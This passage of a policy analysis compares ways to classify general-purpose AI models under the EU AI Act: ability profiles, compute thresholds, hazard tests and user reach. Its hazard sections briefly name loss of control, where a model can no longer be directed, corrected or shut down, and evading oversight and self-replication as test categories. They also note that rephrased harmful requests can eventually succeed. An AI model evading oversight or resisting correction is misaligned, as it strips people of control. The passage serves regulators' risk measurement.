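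Their defence is that the categories only have to be understandable to people and useful for predicting results. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the categories predict results in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They trained a simple program to predict which items a model would get right from different descriptions of the items. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.84 with ADeLe's scales, 0.73 with a single rating of how difficult each item looked, and 0.66 with Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use.

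This suggests that ADeLe's categories measure something real, though not that they are the right ones. It also gives some support to the case for a single score, because one crude difficulty rating achieved about two thirds of the improvement over chance that ADeLe achieved with 19 scales.

### How ADeLe measures an ability

Zhou and colleagues start with 18 rubrics, which are written guides for judging how much of something a question demands. Each describes six levels, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without demanding more ability. For instance, getting ten additions all correct is harder than getting one correct, but the arithmetic is no more advanced. A nineteenth scale records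 how hard the answer is to guess.

The researchers then collected items from 20 published benchmarks and removed those that were hard to mark or seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered. This left 16,108. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each item a level on every rubric, producing 289,944 labels.

To check the labels, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. Before the discussion, the raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.83. They knew the project well, so outsiders might agree less. For the 2026 version, the team repeated the labelling with two other models. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83 and a much smaller Llama model 0.74, so the method works with models other than GPT-4o but needs a fairly capable one.

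Once the items are labelled, a tester can run any new model on them and mark its answers. But most items make several demands at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which ability was lacking. To measure an ability at level 2 with ADeLe, the tester therefore keeps only items that demand level 2 of that ability and no more than level 2 of any other. In one of the paper's examples, three questions all demand level 2 of the ability to identify relevant information. The tester keeps the question about population, but discards one that also makes some level 3 demands and a medical question that makes a level 5 demand.

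The rule leaves fewer than a quarter of the items for measuring knowledge of natural science. It also doesn't completely isolate an ability, because it keeps items in which another demand is equally high. If a question demands level 4 science and level 4 logic, a model could fail it for lack of either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore depend on which demands tend to occur together in the collection. Repeating hard items won't change an ability score, but replacing them with items that mix demands differently could.

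For each ability, the tester next calculates the share of correct answers at each level and fits the same kind of curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, with the level of demand in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so an ability of 4.3 does not mean that the model can reliably do everything up to that level. If the curve has a slope of 1, a model with that ability would get 79% of level 3 items and 33% of level 5 items right.

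The 50% point is a convention from human testing, and it may be the wrong point for judging risk. The same model would still succeed one time in five at level 5.7. If a user can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer, one success in five may be enough.

### A worked example

A hypothetical logic puzzle has four short sentences about who sits next to whom. All the information is in plain view, so the puzzle requires only level 1 attention and search. It requires level 2 comprehension, level 3 abstraction and level 4 logical reasoning, and no other demand is above level 2.

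The puzzle counts towards the logic curve at level 4 because none of its other demands is higher. It does not count towards the attention curve at level 1 because its logic demand is higher. For the same reason, the tester leaves it out when measuring comprehension and abstraction.

Suppose a model gets 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12% of the logic items right at levels 1 to 5. The curve passes through 50% at level 3, so the model's ability in logical reasoning is 3.0. If its ability in attention and search is 4.5, and that curve is equally steep, it should meet the puzzle's attention demand about 97% of the time but its logic demand only 27% of the time. The model will probably fail the puzzle, and its profile shows that the logic demand is the likely reason.

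This failure would count as one lost point in an average, the same as failing to find a date in a long document, but in the profile it counts only as evidence about logic. Zhou and colleagues also use such comparisons to predict results on tasks that are new to a model.

### What a level means in human terms

A regulator can't yet tell from a score of 4 on this scale whether a model performs "competently", the word used in Article 3(63). Burden and colleagues suggest relating the levels to human performance through norming, which means testing people on the same items and recording how many succeed. Success would then be ten times rarer at each level, so that one person in 1,000 could meet a level 3 demand and one in 100,000 could meet a level 5 demand.

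So far this is a proposal. The existing levels come from the rubrics, whose writers had human success rates in mind but did not measure them for each item. The two papers also describe the levels differently. Zhou and colleagues use a rule of thumb that about one person in 100 can answer a level 3 question, but their formal definition, based on the chance that at least one person in a sample of 1,000 succeeds, works out at about three in 1,000. Burden and colleagues' figure is one in 1,000. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of ten, or one whole level, which is the gap between cut-offs of 3 and 4.

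Norming is practical for the lower levels. Burden and colleagues estimate that a few dozen answers per item are enough where one person in ten or one in 100 succeeds, and they would recruit participants through an online platform such as Prolific. At level 5, a tester would need about 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer, and would still have a 37% chance of seeing none. On multiple-choice items with ten options, one person in ten will be right by luck, so the tester would have to correct for guessing before interpreting the results.

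Burden and colleagues offer three ways to handle the shortage of people. A tester could norm the middle of the scale and extend the curve upwards, use a language model to pick out the hardest items and give only those to experts, or recruit people who are likely to succeed. Extending the curve assumes that it keeps its shape where nobody has measured it. Recruiting experts can show that someone can solve an item, but not how rare such people are. The choice of people also matters lower on the scale, because a scientific question will look much easier if the sample consists of graduates.

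### From a profile to a yes or no

A model either belongs to a legal category or does not, so somebody has to turn the six scores into a single decision. Burden and colleagues compare two kinds of rule. A regulator can average the scores and set a cut-off for the average, or set a cut-off for each domain and count how many the model passes.

There are several kinds of average. The arithmetic mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one, while the geometric mean does so less and the harmonic mean less still. For a model with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2, the three means are 5.0, 4.6 and 4.0. Burden and colleagues calculated all three for 15 models, using ADeLe results. Eight models had means above 3:

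| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 |

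The choice of mean hardly matters here. The same models pass under all three means at cut-offs of 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. Burden and colleagues say this is because most of the models have fairly balanced abilities, and they suggest using the arithmetic mean, as it is the simplest.

The three means are weak evidence that GPT-4o's profile is balanced, because they stay close together even when a profile is quite uneven. A model with half its scores at 3.42 and half at 4.38 would have the same three means as GPT-4o, although those scores are nearly a whole level apart, or almost a factor of ten in human terms. Any average discards much of the information that the profile was supposed to preserve.

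Moving the cut-off makes a much bigger difference. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a cut-off, but they say 4.0 captures the models that users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's mean in their table is 3.90, so it fails at 4.0 whichever average the regulator uses. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 passes at 4.0.

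This may be a slip in the text, but it removes the main reason given for choosing a cut-off of 4.0. Lowering the cut-off to 3.75 would include GPT-4o and exclude Llama-3.1-405B by 0.02, a difference that could easily be noise.

All these cut-offs are also much stricter than the Act's own guidance. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as showing significant generality. Zhou and colleagues list the sizes of 11 of the 15 models, and all 11 have about a billion parameters or more. Only two reach 4.0. A regulator using that cut-off would have to explain why a test should exclude models that the recital appears to include.

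Counting domains is just as sensitive. If a model must reach the cut-off in every domain, one weak spot excludes it, and the list of qualifying models shrinks quickly as the cut-off rises. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three domains out of four, because even the best models have occasional blind spots. But their analysis counts six scores separately, with two each for comprehension and reasoning and one each for attention and abstraction. For models near the cut-off, requiring one more or one fewer pass can change whether they qualify.

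### Adapting the profile to systemic risk

A regulator extending the framework to systemic risk could skip human norming. Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced models rather than with people, so the regulator could compare two profiles directly. If the reference model scored 5.1 in logical reasoning and a new model scored 5.2, the new model would match it in that ability, regardless of how many people could do the same.

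The rule for combining scores would need more thought. When the question is whether a model is general-purpose, it makes sense for weaknesses to count against it, and Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to regulators who want to apply the label cautiously. When the question is systemic risk, a cautious rule would keep weaknesses from offsetting strengths. A model with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2 may be dangerous because of the sixes, despite the 2. A regulator could classify any model that matches the reference model in at least one ability, but that might include many narrow and fairly harmless models. It is unclear from the phrase "match or exceed the capabilities" whether one ability is enough.

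The regulator would also need to reconsider which abilities to measure. The framework's four domains were chosen as a minimum for generality and may not be the ones that matter for harm. The framework also leaves out ADeLe's five knowledge scales, including the one for natural science. The regulator may need to measure propensities as well, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to propensities, and *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of ADeLe's co-authors, argues that such measurements could help test whether models are aligned with human intentions and remain under control.

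Profiles could also help assess models that other companies have modified. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing a model's profile before and after the change. This could reveal a large gain in one ability that an average would mostly hide. However, they found it hard to say how much a model should have to change to count as new.

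The most serious obstacle is at the top of the scale, where models have to be compared for systemic risk. Zhou and colleagues report that their collection has very few good items at level 5 or above. Even on its low-effort setting, OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of all the items correctly, and later models have even less room to show a difference. o1's average of 5.33 is already above the highest level the rubrics describe.

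A score above 5 depends heavily on how the analyst extends the curve. ADeLe does this by adding an artificial point, a success rate of zero at level 20, and giving it as much weight as all the real results combined. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the hardest items into levels from 5 to 10+, and harder questions to fill those levels.

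## Training compute as the first trigger

A basket score and an ability profile both require a finished model, questions that are still hard enough, and a tester who runs them properly. Training compute can be measured without any of these, so many specialists would use it to decide which models the Commission looks at first and leave performance tests for afterwards. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main academic case for this, calling compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the Joint Research Centre, apply the argument to the AI Act. Lennart Heim co-wrote both works, so they aren't independent opinions.

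### Why compute might come first

One advantage of a compute threshold is that it can give the Commission early notice. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, because committing that many chips requires planning. Large runs usually last two to four months, so the Commission could learn about a model well before anyone could test it on benchmarks.

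Compute is also fairly easy to check, because there are two separate ways to calculate it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both formulas:

- From the hardware: compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of that peak achieved.
- From the model: compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

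The second formula includes a six because, during training, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction and about four more to correct its parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how chip use can help check a declared compute figure. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens for a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. If they ran at 40% of their peak, the middle of the usual range, training would have taken 67 days. An auditor who found that the same chips had been in use for 200 days would have good reason to question the declared figure.

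Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 sets of estimates and found an average difference of a factor of 1.4. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the model's actual training compute could therefore be slightly over the threshold. This affects few models, because their training compute differs by factors of ten and a hundred.

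Training compute is harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can easily make a model do badly on a benchmark, whereas cutting the training compute normally produces a worse model. Compute also rises with spending, so a compute threshold excludes small developers. With this threshold, the regulator doesn't have to decide whether skill in biology should count for more than skill in programming.

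Training compute is a useful trigger only if it predicts capability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models showing that larger training runs produced better predictions of text. After pre-training, they say, compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on any single one. Compute is therefore a better guide to general capability than to a particular dangerous skill.

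### Who can do the checking

These checks depend on access to the provider's records. Epoch AI, working from public information, rates only nine of its estimates for the 33 largest models as high-precision. When a developer discloses too little about a language model, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, whose compute is known to be 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold when the true figure is below it. Outsiders' compute estimates therefore often depend on the choice of benchmarks.

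The Commission can ask providers for their records, but it would have more trouble finding a training run that nobody had declared. Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers and making cloud companies identify their biggest customers. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

Which compute to count is also open to some debate. Suppose a developer builds one model from the parameters of ten others, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines would count the compute used to train all ten, at least 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which leaves the combined model below the threshold. They concede that this could let a developer hide compute, but have seen no sign of anyone doing so.

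### Why the link is loosening

Developers keep getting more from the same amount of compute through better data, more efficient designs and new training methods. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on high-quality synthetic data. The extra training used about 2% as much compute as the original run, an increase that would barely register in a measure that works in powers of ten.

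Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Erben and colleagues say that DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of R1's compute budget on post-training and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning. They admit they wouldn't have predicted such a shift a year earlier. Ivanov estimates that about half of recent progress in open reasoning models happened at fixed perplexity, which suggests that R1 was no exception.

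Computation at run time further weakens the link between training compute and ability, because the legal total excludes it. OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, has a mean ability of 4.44 in the ADeLe results that Burden and colleagues report, compared with 3.90 for GPT-4o. Yet Epoch AI thinks o1-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because it is small, and estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. Run-time computation may not explain the whole difference, since reinforcement learning also contributed to o1-mini's score, but the threshold captures neither contribution.

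### A small model that beats a large one

Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, produces the sharpest contrast. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several small models from the Qwen family. The table lists their mean abilities and training compute. The compute figures for the distilled models are approximate. They are Epoch AI's figure for Qwen-2.5 72B scaled down in proportion to model size, assuming the smaller models saw the same amount of data.

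| Model | Mean ability | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 4.40 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 0.35 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 4.13 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 0.15 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 3.68 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 0.08 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 2.85 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 0.02 |

The 32-billion-parameter model scores two thirds of a level higher than Llama with about one eleventh of the compute. Even the 7-billion-parameter model almost matches Llama with about a fiftieth of the compute. Llama is the only one of the five models that the law presumes to have high-impact capabilities.

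The comparison favors the distilled models. They learned to reason at length before answering and Llama didn't, so they used more computation during the test. The mean also leaves out ADeLe's knowledge scales, on which a model with 405 billion parameters would probably do better. The 32B model therefore may not be the more capable of the two at everything. But on the abilities that Burden and colleagues chose as the core of generality, ranking the two models by training compute puts them in the wrong order.

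One possible fix is to count the teacher model's compute toward the student's total. The Commission's guidelines mostly don't require this. A provider must count the compute used to train the parameters it started from, here those of the Qwen base model, and the compute the teacher used to generate any data that isn't public, including answers the developer threw away. It doesn't have to count the teacher's own training. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a teacher that doesn't change during the process.

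The compute that the provider does have to count is small. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters generates ten billion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.2% of the 32B model's total. If the provider keeps only one answer in ten, it has to generate ten times as many, but the share is still only about 2%.

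Counting the teacher's full training would make the measure worse, though it would seem fairer because much of the student's ability came from there. All four distilled models had the same teacher, yet their mean abilities run from 2.85 to 4.40. Adding the same large number to each model's total would make the totals proportionally closer and obscure these differences. A developer that used public data containing another model's answers might also have to count a training run it knew nothing about. The addition might not have changed the outcome here, because neither R1 nor DeepSeek-V3, the model beneath it, is among the models Epoch AI places above 10^25. The Commission's rule is better, but no method of counting compute will identify a capable distilled model, so such models have to be tested.

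### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It believes another 22 fall below that threshold but can't confidently rule them out. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. Epoch AI doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately.

The list mixes leading models of their time with several that were never close to the frontier or have long since fallen behind. It includes GPT-4 from 2023, Aramco's Metabrain and Inflection-2, whose developer reported almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. People who want a higher threshold mainly object to this mix. In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The AI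 researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it, together with a mechanism for rebuttal.

Pressure for a revision continued in 2026, Bertuzzi reported, but a revision was not among the subjects the scientific panel discussed on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the areas of the panel's initial work as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

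### Up or down?

Whether the old threshold should be raised or lowered depends on its aim. To catch every model with a given level of capability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient, but to catch the most advanced models, it should rise with the largest training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The Act's definition compares models with "the most advanced" ones, which favours raising the threshold. If it had risen at the same rate as the largest training runs since 2023, it would now be around 10^27.

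Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, with reviews twice a year. They want the rule to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the AI Office can examine only a limited number. Only two models on Epoch AI's list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have numerical estimates above 10^26, though eight others have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. If the central projection is right, the recommended threshold goes from catching too few models to catching too many in about a year and a half, so the reviews matter more than the number chosen.

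California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer's duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They note that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fall below this threshold on estimated compute. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but well below California's.

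The threshold also works differently in each law. In California, it is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below it isn't one, however capable. In the EU, it creates a rebuttable presumption, and the Commission can still designate models below it. A high threshold is therefore less risky in the EU, provided the Commission actually examines models below it.

### What the tests would have to add

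Cohere argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk. The company had an interest in saying so, but few defenders of thresholds would disagree. Heim and Koessler present compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. Erben and colleagues add that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Act has a second way to cover models the threshold misses. This answers Cohere's objection well as long as someone corrects the filter's mistakes, which takes different tests for models it wrongly includes than for models it wrongly leaves out.

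If an unremarkable model is above the compute threshold, the test has to show that it doesn't match the most advanced models. The provider wants a low score, and a careless set-up will produce one, as happened with DeepSeek-R1 in the basket-score example. A rebuttal therefore requires testing few models, but with a lot of effort on each. Somebody other than the provider should run or supervise the test. The model should have good tools and plenty of time to answer, and the tasks should be varied enough to reveal any remaining strength.

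Too many models fall below the threshold for the Commission to examine them all closely. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly the amount needed for a model with a billion parameters. Subtracting the 33 above the threshold leaves about 290. The Commission could still afford a cheap first test of each. At $1,000 per model, the point at which Hobbhahn and colleagues would start to worry about a benchmark's cost, testing all 290 once would cost $290,000.

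Erben and colleagues suggest comparing each model's performance with its declared compute and investigating any that do unusually well. They meant this to catch false declarations, but it would also flag very efficient models from honest developers, and the distilled 32B model would stand out at once. The test would have to let models reason at length, or it would miss much of what small models can do. It would also have to report each ability separately. Even then, a small model built for biology could do badly on every general question and go unnoticed.

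## Tests for specific hazards, and reach

A compute threshold and a general performance test could both miss a small model built for biology. Some researchers therefore want the Commission to test directly for the specific dangers it worries about, and to count how many people use a model. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another report in the Joint Research Centre's collection, argues for direct tests. Joaquin Vanschoren also co-wrote the basket-score proposal and the collection's report on reach, and he presents the three as parts of one recommendation.

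He argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. A model with average scores in mathematics and general knowledge might be very useful to someone planning a cyberattack, and those scores wouldn't reveal it.

### Two triggers

Vanschoren recommends classifying models on "a combination" of high general capability and a demonstrated tendency towards particular harms, which hazard-specific tests would measure. He wants these tests to catch models regardless of their general intelligence, which works only if meeting either criterion is enough, although "a combination" could mean that a model must meet both.

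The hazards come from the Code of Practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the code must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, where a model makes it easier to build or obtain such weapons.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups, or of people making important decisions.
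- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model.

The second trigger has a weak basis in the Act, because Annex XIII directs the Commission to consider evaluations of a model's *capabilities* and doesn't mention its tendencies. Also, if a model entered the stricter tier because it complied with requests to help with attacks, its provider could train it to refuse and then ask for it to be removed from the tier, even though its capabilities would be the same. If anyone can download the model, other people could then train the refusals away. A hazard test used for classification should therefore measure what a model can do with its refusals removed.

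Hazard tests are expensive, so Vanschoren would test models in two tiers. The first would screen every general-purpose model cheaply, using the basket of benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps with simulated users. A model that scored low and showed no warning signs would normally need no further testing. The second tier would apply detailed hazard tests to models that scored above the capability cut-off, and to any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure.

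The initial screen includes no test for cyberattacks or weapons. A model that has a low general score but is good at biology would reach the second tier only if somebody already knew it was meant for a sensitive field. Adding a short test for each hazard would improve the screen with fairly little extra work.

Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing quite mature, but thinks tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. A survey he cites found 144 sets of safety tests, many very narrow. His example for loss of control is a measure by the research group METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. That is close to a test of general performance, so the two triggers would partly measure the same thing.

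### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) deals with harms that depend on how many people use a model. It defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Reading an article that a model wrote doesn't count, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count toward every major model's reach.

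Their main concern is bias. A chatbot might favour one side in politics, repeat stereotypes about women or treat American customs as normal everywhere. One slanted answer hardly matters, but millions with the same slant could gradually change what a society believes, even if the model isn't at the frontier.

Suppose chatbot A has a mediocre general score and 40 million users in the EU, while chatbot B has an excellent score and 50,000 users. Each user asks five political questions a month. A slants 2% of its answers and B slants 0.5%. A then gives 4 million slanted answers a month, 3,200 times as many as B's 1,250. The effects add up if A always favours the same party, but many will cancel out if the direction of the slant is random.

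The comparison comes out differently for weapons. If A isn't capable enough to help anyone make a pathogen, it doesn't matter that it has 40 million users. B is dangerous if even one of its 50,000 users is malicious. Reach therefore matters most for harms that build up in small amounts, and capability for harms that one person can cause. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think the harms it does cause are almost certainly happening already.

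The Act supports counting users when assessing systemic risk, though not consistently. Under Recital 111, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or" a significant market impact due to its reach. That is broader than the binding definition in Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model the Commission designated for its reach alone would therefore have a serious argument for challenging the designation in court.

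The presumption in Annex XIII at 10,000 registered business users depends, in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, on whether the model is available to them, not on whether they use it. A little-used model might therefore meet the threshold as soon as a large cloud company added it to its catalogue. The annex gives no number for end-users. Röttger and colleagues suggest considering reach only when a model has millions of users, which would limit the criterion to a few very popular models.

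Röttger and colleagues propose that the companies offering a model report how many users it has every month, counting only people who send more than a minimum number of requests. If a developer connects the model to an app with two million users, the company supplying the model sees a single customer, so the app's operator would have to report as well. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

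The report rejects two easier ways to measure how widely a model is used. Download counts and social media mentions measure popularity, not use. Surveys fail because the Act classifies models, and people who use ChatGPT rarely know which model is behind it. Only companies with thousands of users would have to report usage figures, and the report expects there to be hundreds of such companies. It doesn't settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these figures.

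Classification also might do little about the harms that come from a model's reach. The code's four compulsory risks all concern capability, and it treats discrimination and threats to democracy as secondary. Protecting a model against theft does nothing about its political slant, but Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the duties are general enough to cover bias, since a provider could include bias tests in the report it must write on each model. They concede that a reach criterion would burden more companies and might distract a small regulator from the gravest risks.

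### How much of this do ordinary benchmarks cover?

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether popular benchmarks already contain many questions about the code's hazards, which would make separate tests less necessary. They sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks using the code's lists of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. A question could belong to several categories or none.

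Nobody could sort that many questions by hand, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did it. These are some of the results:

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
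| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight, self-replication, or automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the four compulsory risks. They report 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The first figure is misleading because they counted every question about hallucination or bias as a question about manipulation, and added the categories together even though they overlap. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the total, are directly about manipulation, persuasion or deception.

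To check the sorting, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. Gemini's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These are good results, but they are weak evidence that Gemini recognises questions in the rare categories. If Gemini's counts are right, a sample of that size would contain on average about 0.05 CBRN questions and 0.1 cyber questions, so it probably contained neither.

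Gemini also made at least one large mistake. It classified 6,649 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, as measuring the ability to handle several kinds of input, such as images and sound, although MMLU consists entirely of text. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is an illusion, but the category accounts for 81% of all the capability labels in their results.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. The team left out programming tests such as SWE-bench, in which a model uses tools and works with some independence. It also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although its own survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use them. The study includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, but the actual test has only 14,042. The larger number matches the full download, which includes 99,842 practice questions taken from other tests. As a result, developers don't use more than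 half of the questions in the study's whole collection to report scores.

Without the practice questions, the percentages for cyber and CBRN capabilities would roughly double and still be well under 0.1%. The broad finding therefore holds for these six benchmarks, but the zeros don't show that nobody tests for loss of control.

### Building a test around the four risks

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues started from the hazards instead in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the four risks, and published results for 18 models in September 2026. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and the maximum is 100.

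Each model first answers the original item, but this answer doesn't count towards the final score because the model may have seen the item in training. The model then answers four variations: new wording, a more or less formal tone, a different framing, and a follow-up asking it to reconsider. Finally, it gets a realistic scenario with a job description, background documents and a version of the same harmful request.

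The models' scores changed considerably in the scenarios. On the original items, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80. In the scenarios, Qwen fell to 64 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 88. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 to 52. A regulator who used only the original items would have thought that Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally safe.

The team also calculated a worst-case score, which uses each model's least safe response to every item. This score was 14.8 to 36.6 points lower than the average. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since the lowest of five results can't be higher than their average. If a model passed each version of an item 88% of the time and its failures were random, it would pass all five only 53% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average of 88 and a worst-case score of 73, so its failures were concentrated on certain items. The worst case is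 still the better measure for weapons, because a malicious user can rephrase a request until it works.

These scores mostly measure what a model is willing to do. The team's dashboard lets users bring in capability through a formula, in which *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's general capability score from Artificial Analysis, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1:

combined score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

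A capable, well-behaved model might have *s* = 85 and *c* = 60, and a weak, badly behaved one *s* = 45 and *c* = 15. At *w* = 0, the capable model looks much safer, scoring 85 to the weak model's 45. At *w* = 0.5, the scores are 58 and 62, so the weak model looks slightly safer. No experiment can determine the right value of *w*, because it depends on how much one fears a powerful model that usually behaves well. That is a good reason to keep two separate triggers, as Vanschoren proposes, rather than merge them into one grade.

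The two AI judges agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. One person compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. Only 67% of the manipulation items did, so the manipulation scores partly measure something else.

### Do general scores predict the hazards?

A general test with no questions about weapons could still be a good first screen if the models that do well on it also tend to be the dangerous ones. The table below shows how strong that link would have to be. It assumes that the regulator clears the half of models with lower general scores, that the dangerous models are the top tenth on some hazard, and that general and hazard scores both follow a normal distribution.

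| Correlation between general score and hazard | Share of dangerous models that the screen clears |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 6 |
| 0.1 | About 4 in 10 |
| −0.57 | Nearly 9 in 10 |

Measured correlations with general capability cover this entire range, even for one hazard. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. The tests' correlations with general capability ranged from −0.57 to 0.90. Seven models came first on at least one test, and one of them, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two and last on another. Among the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between pairs was only 0.25.

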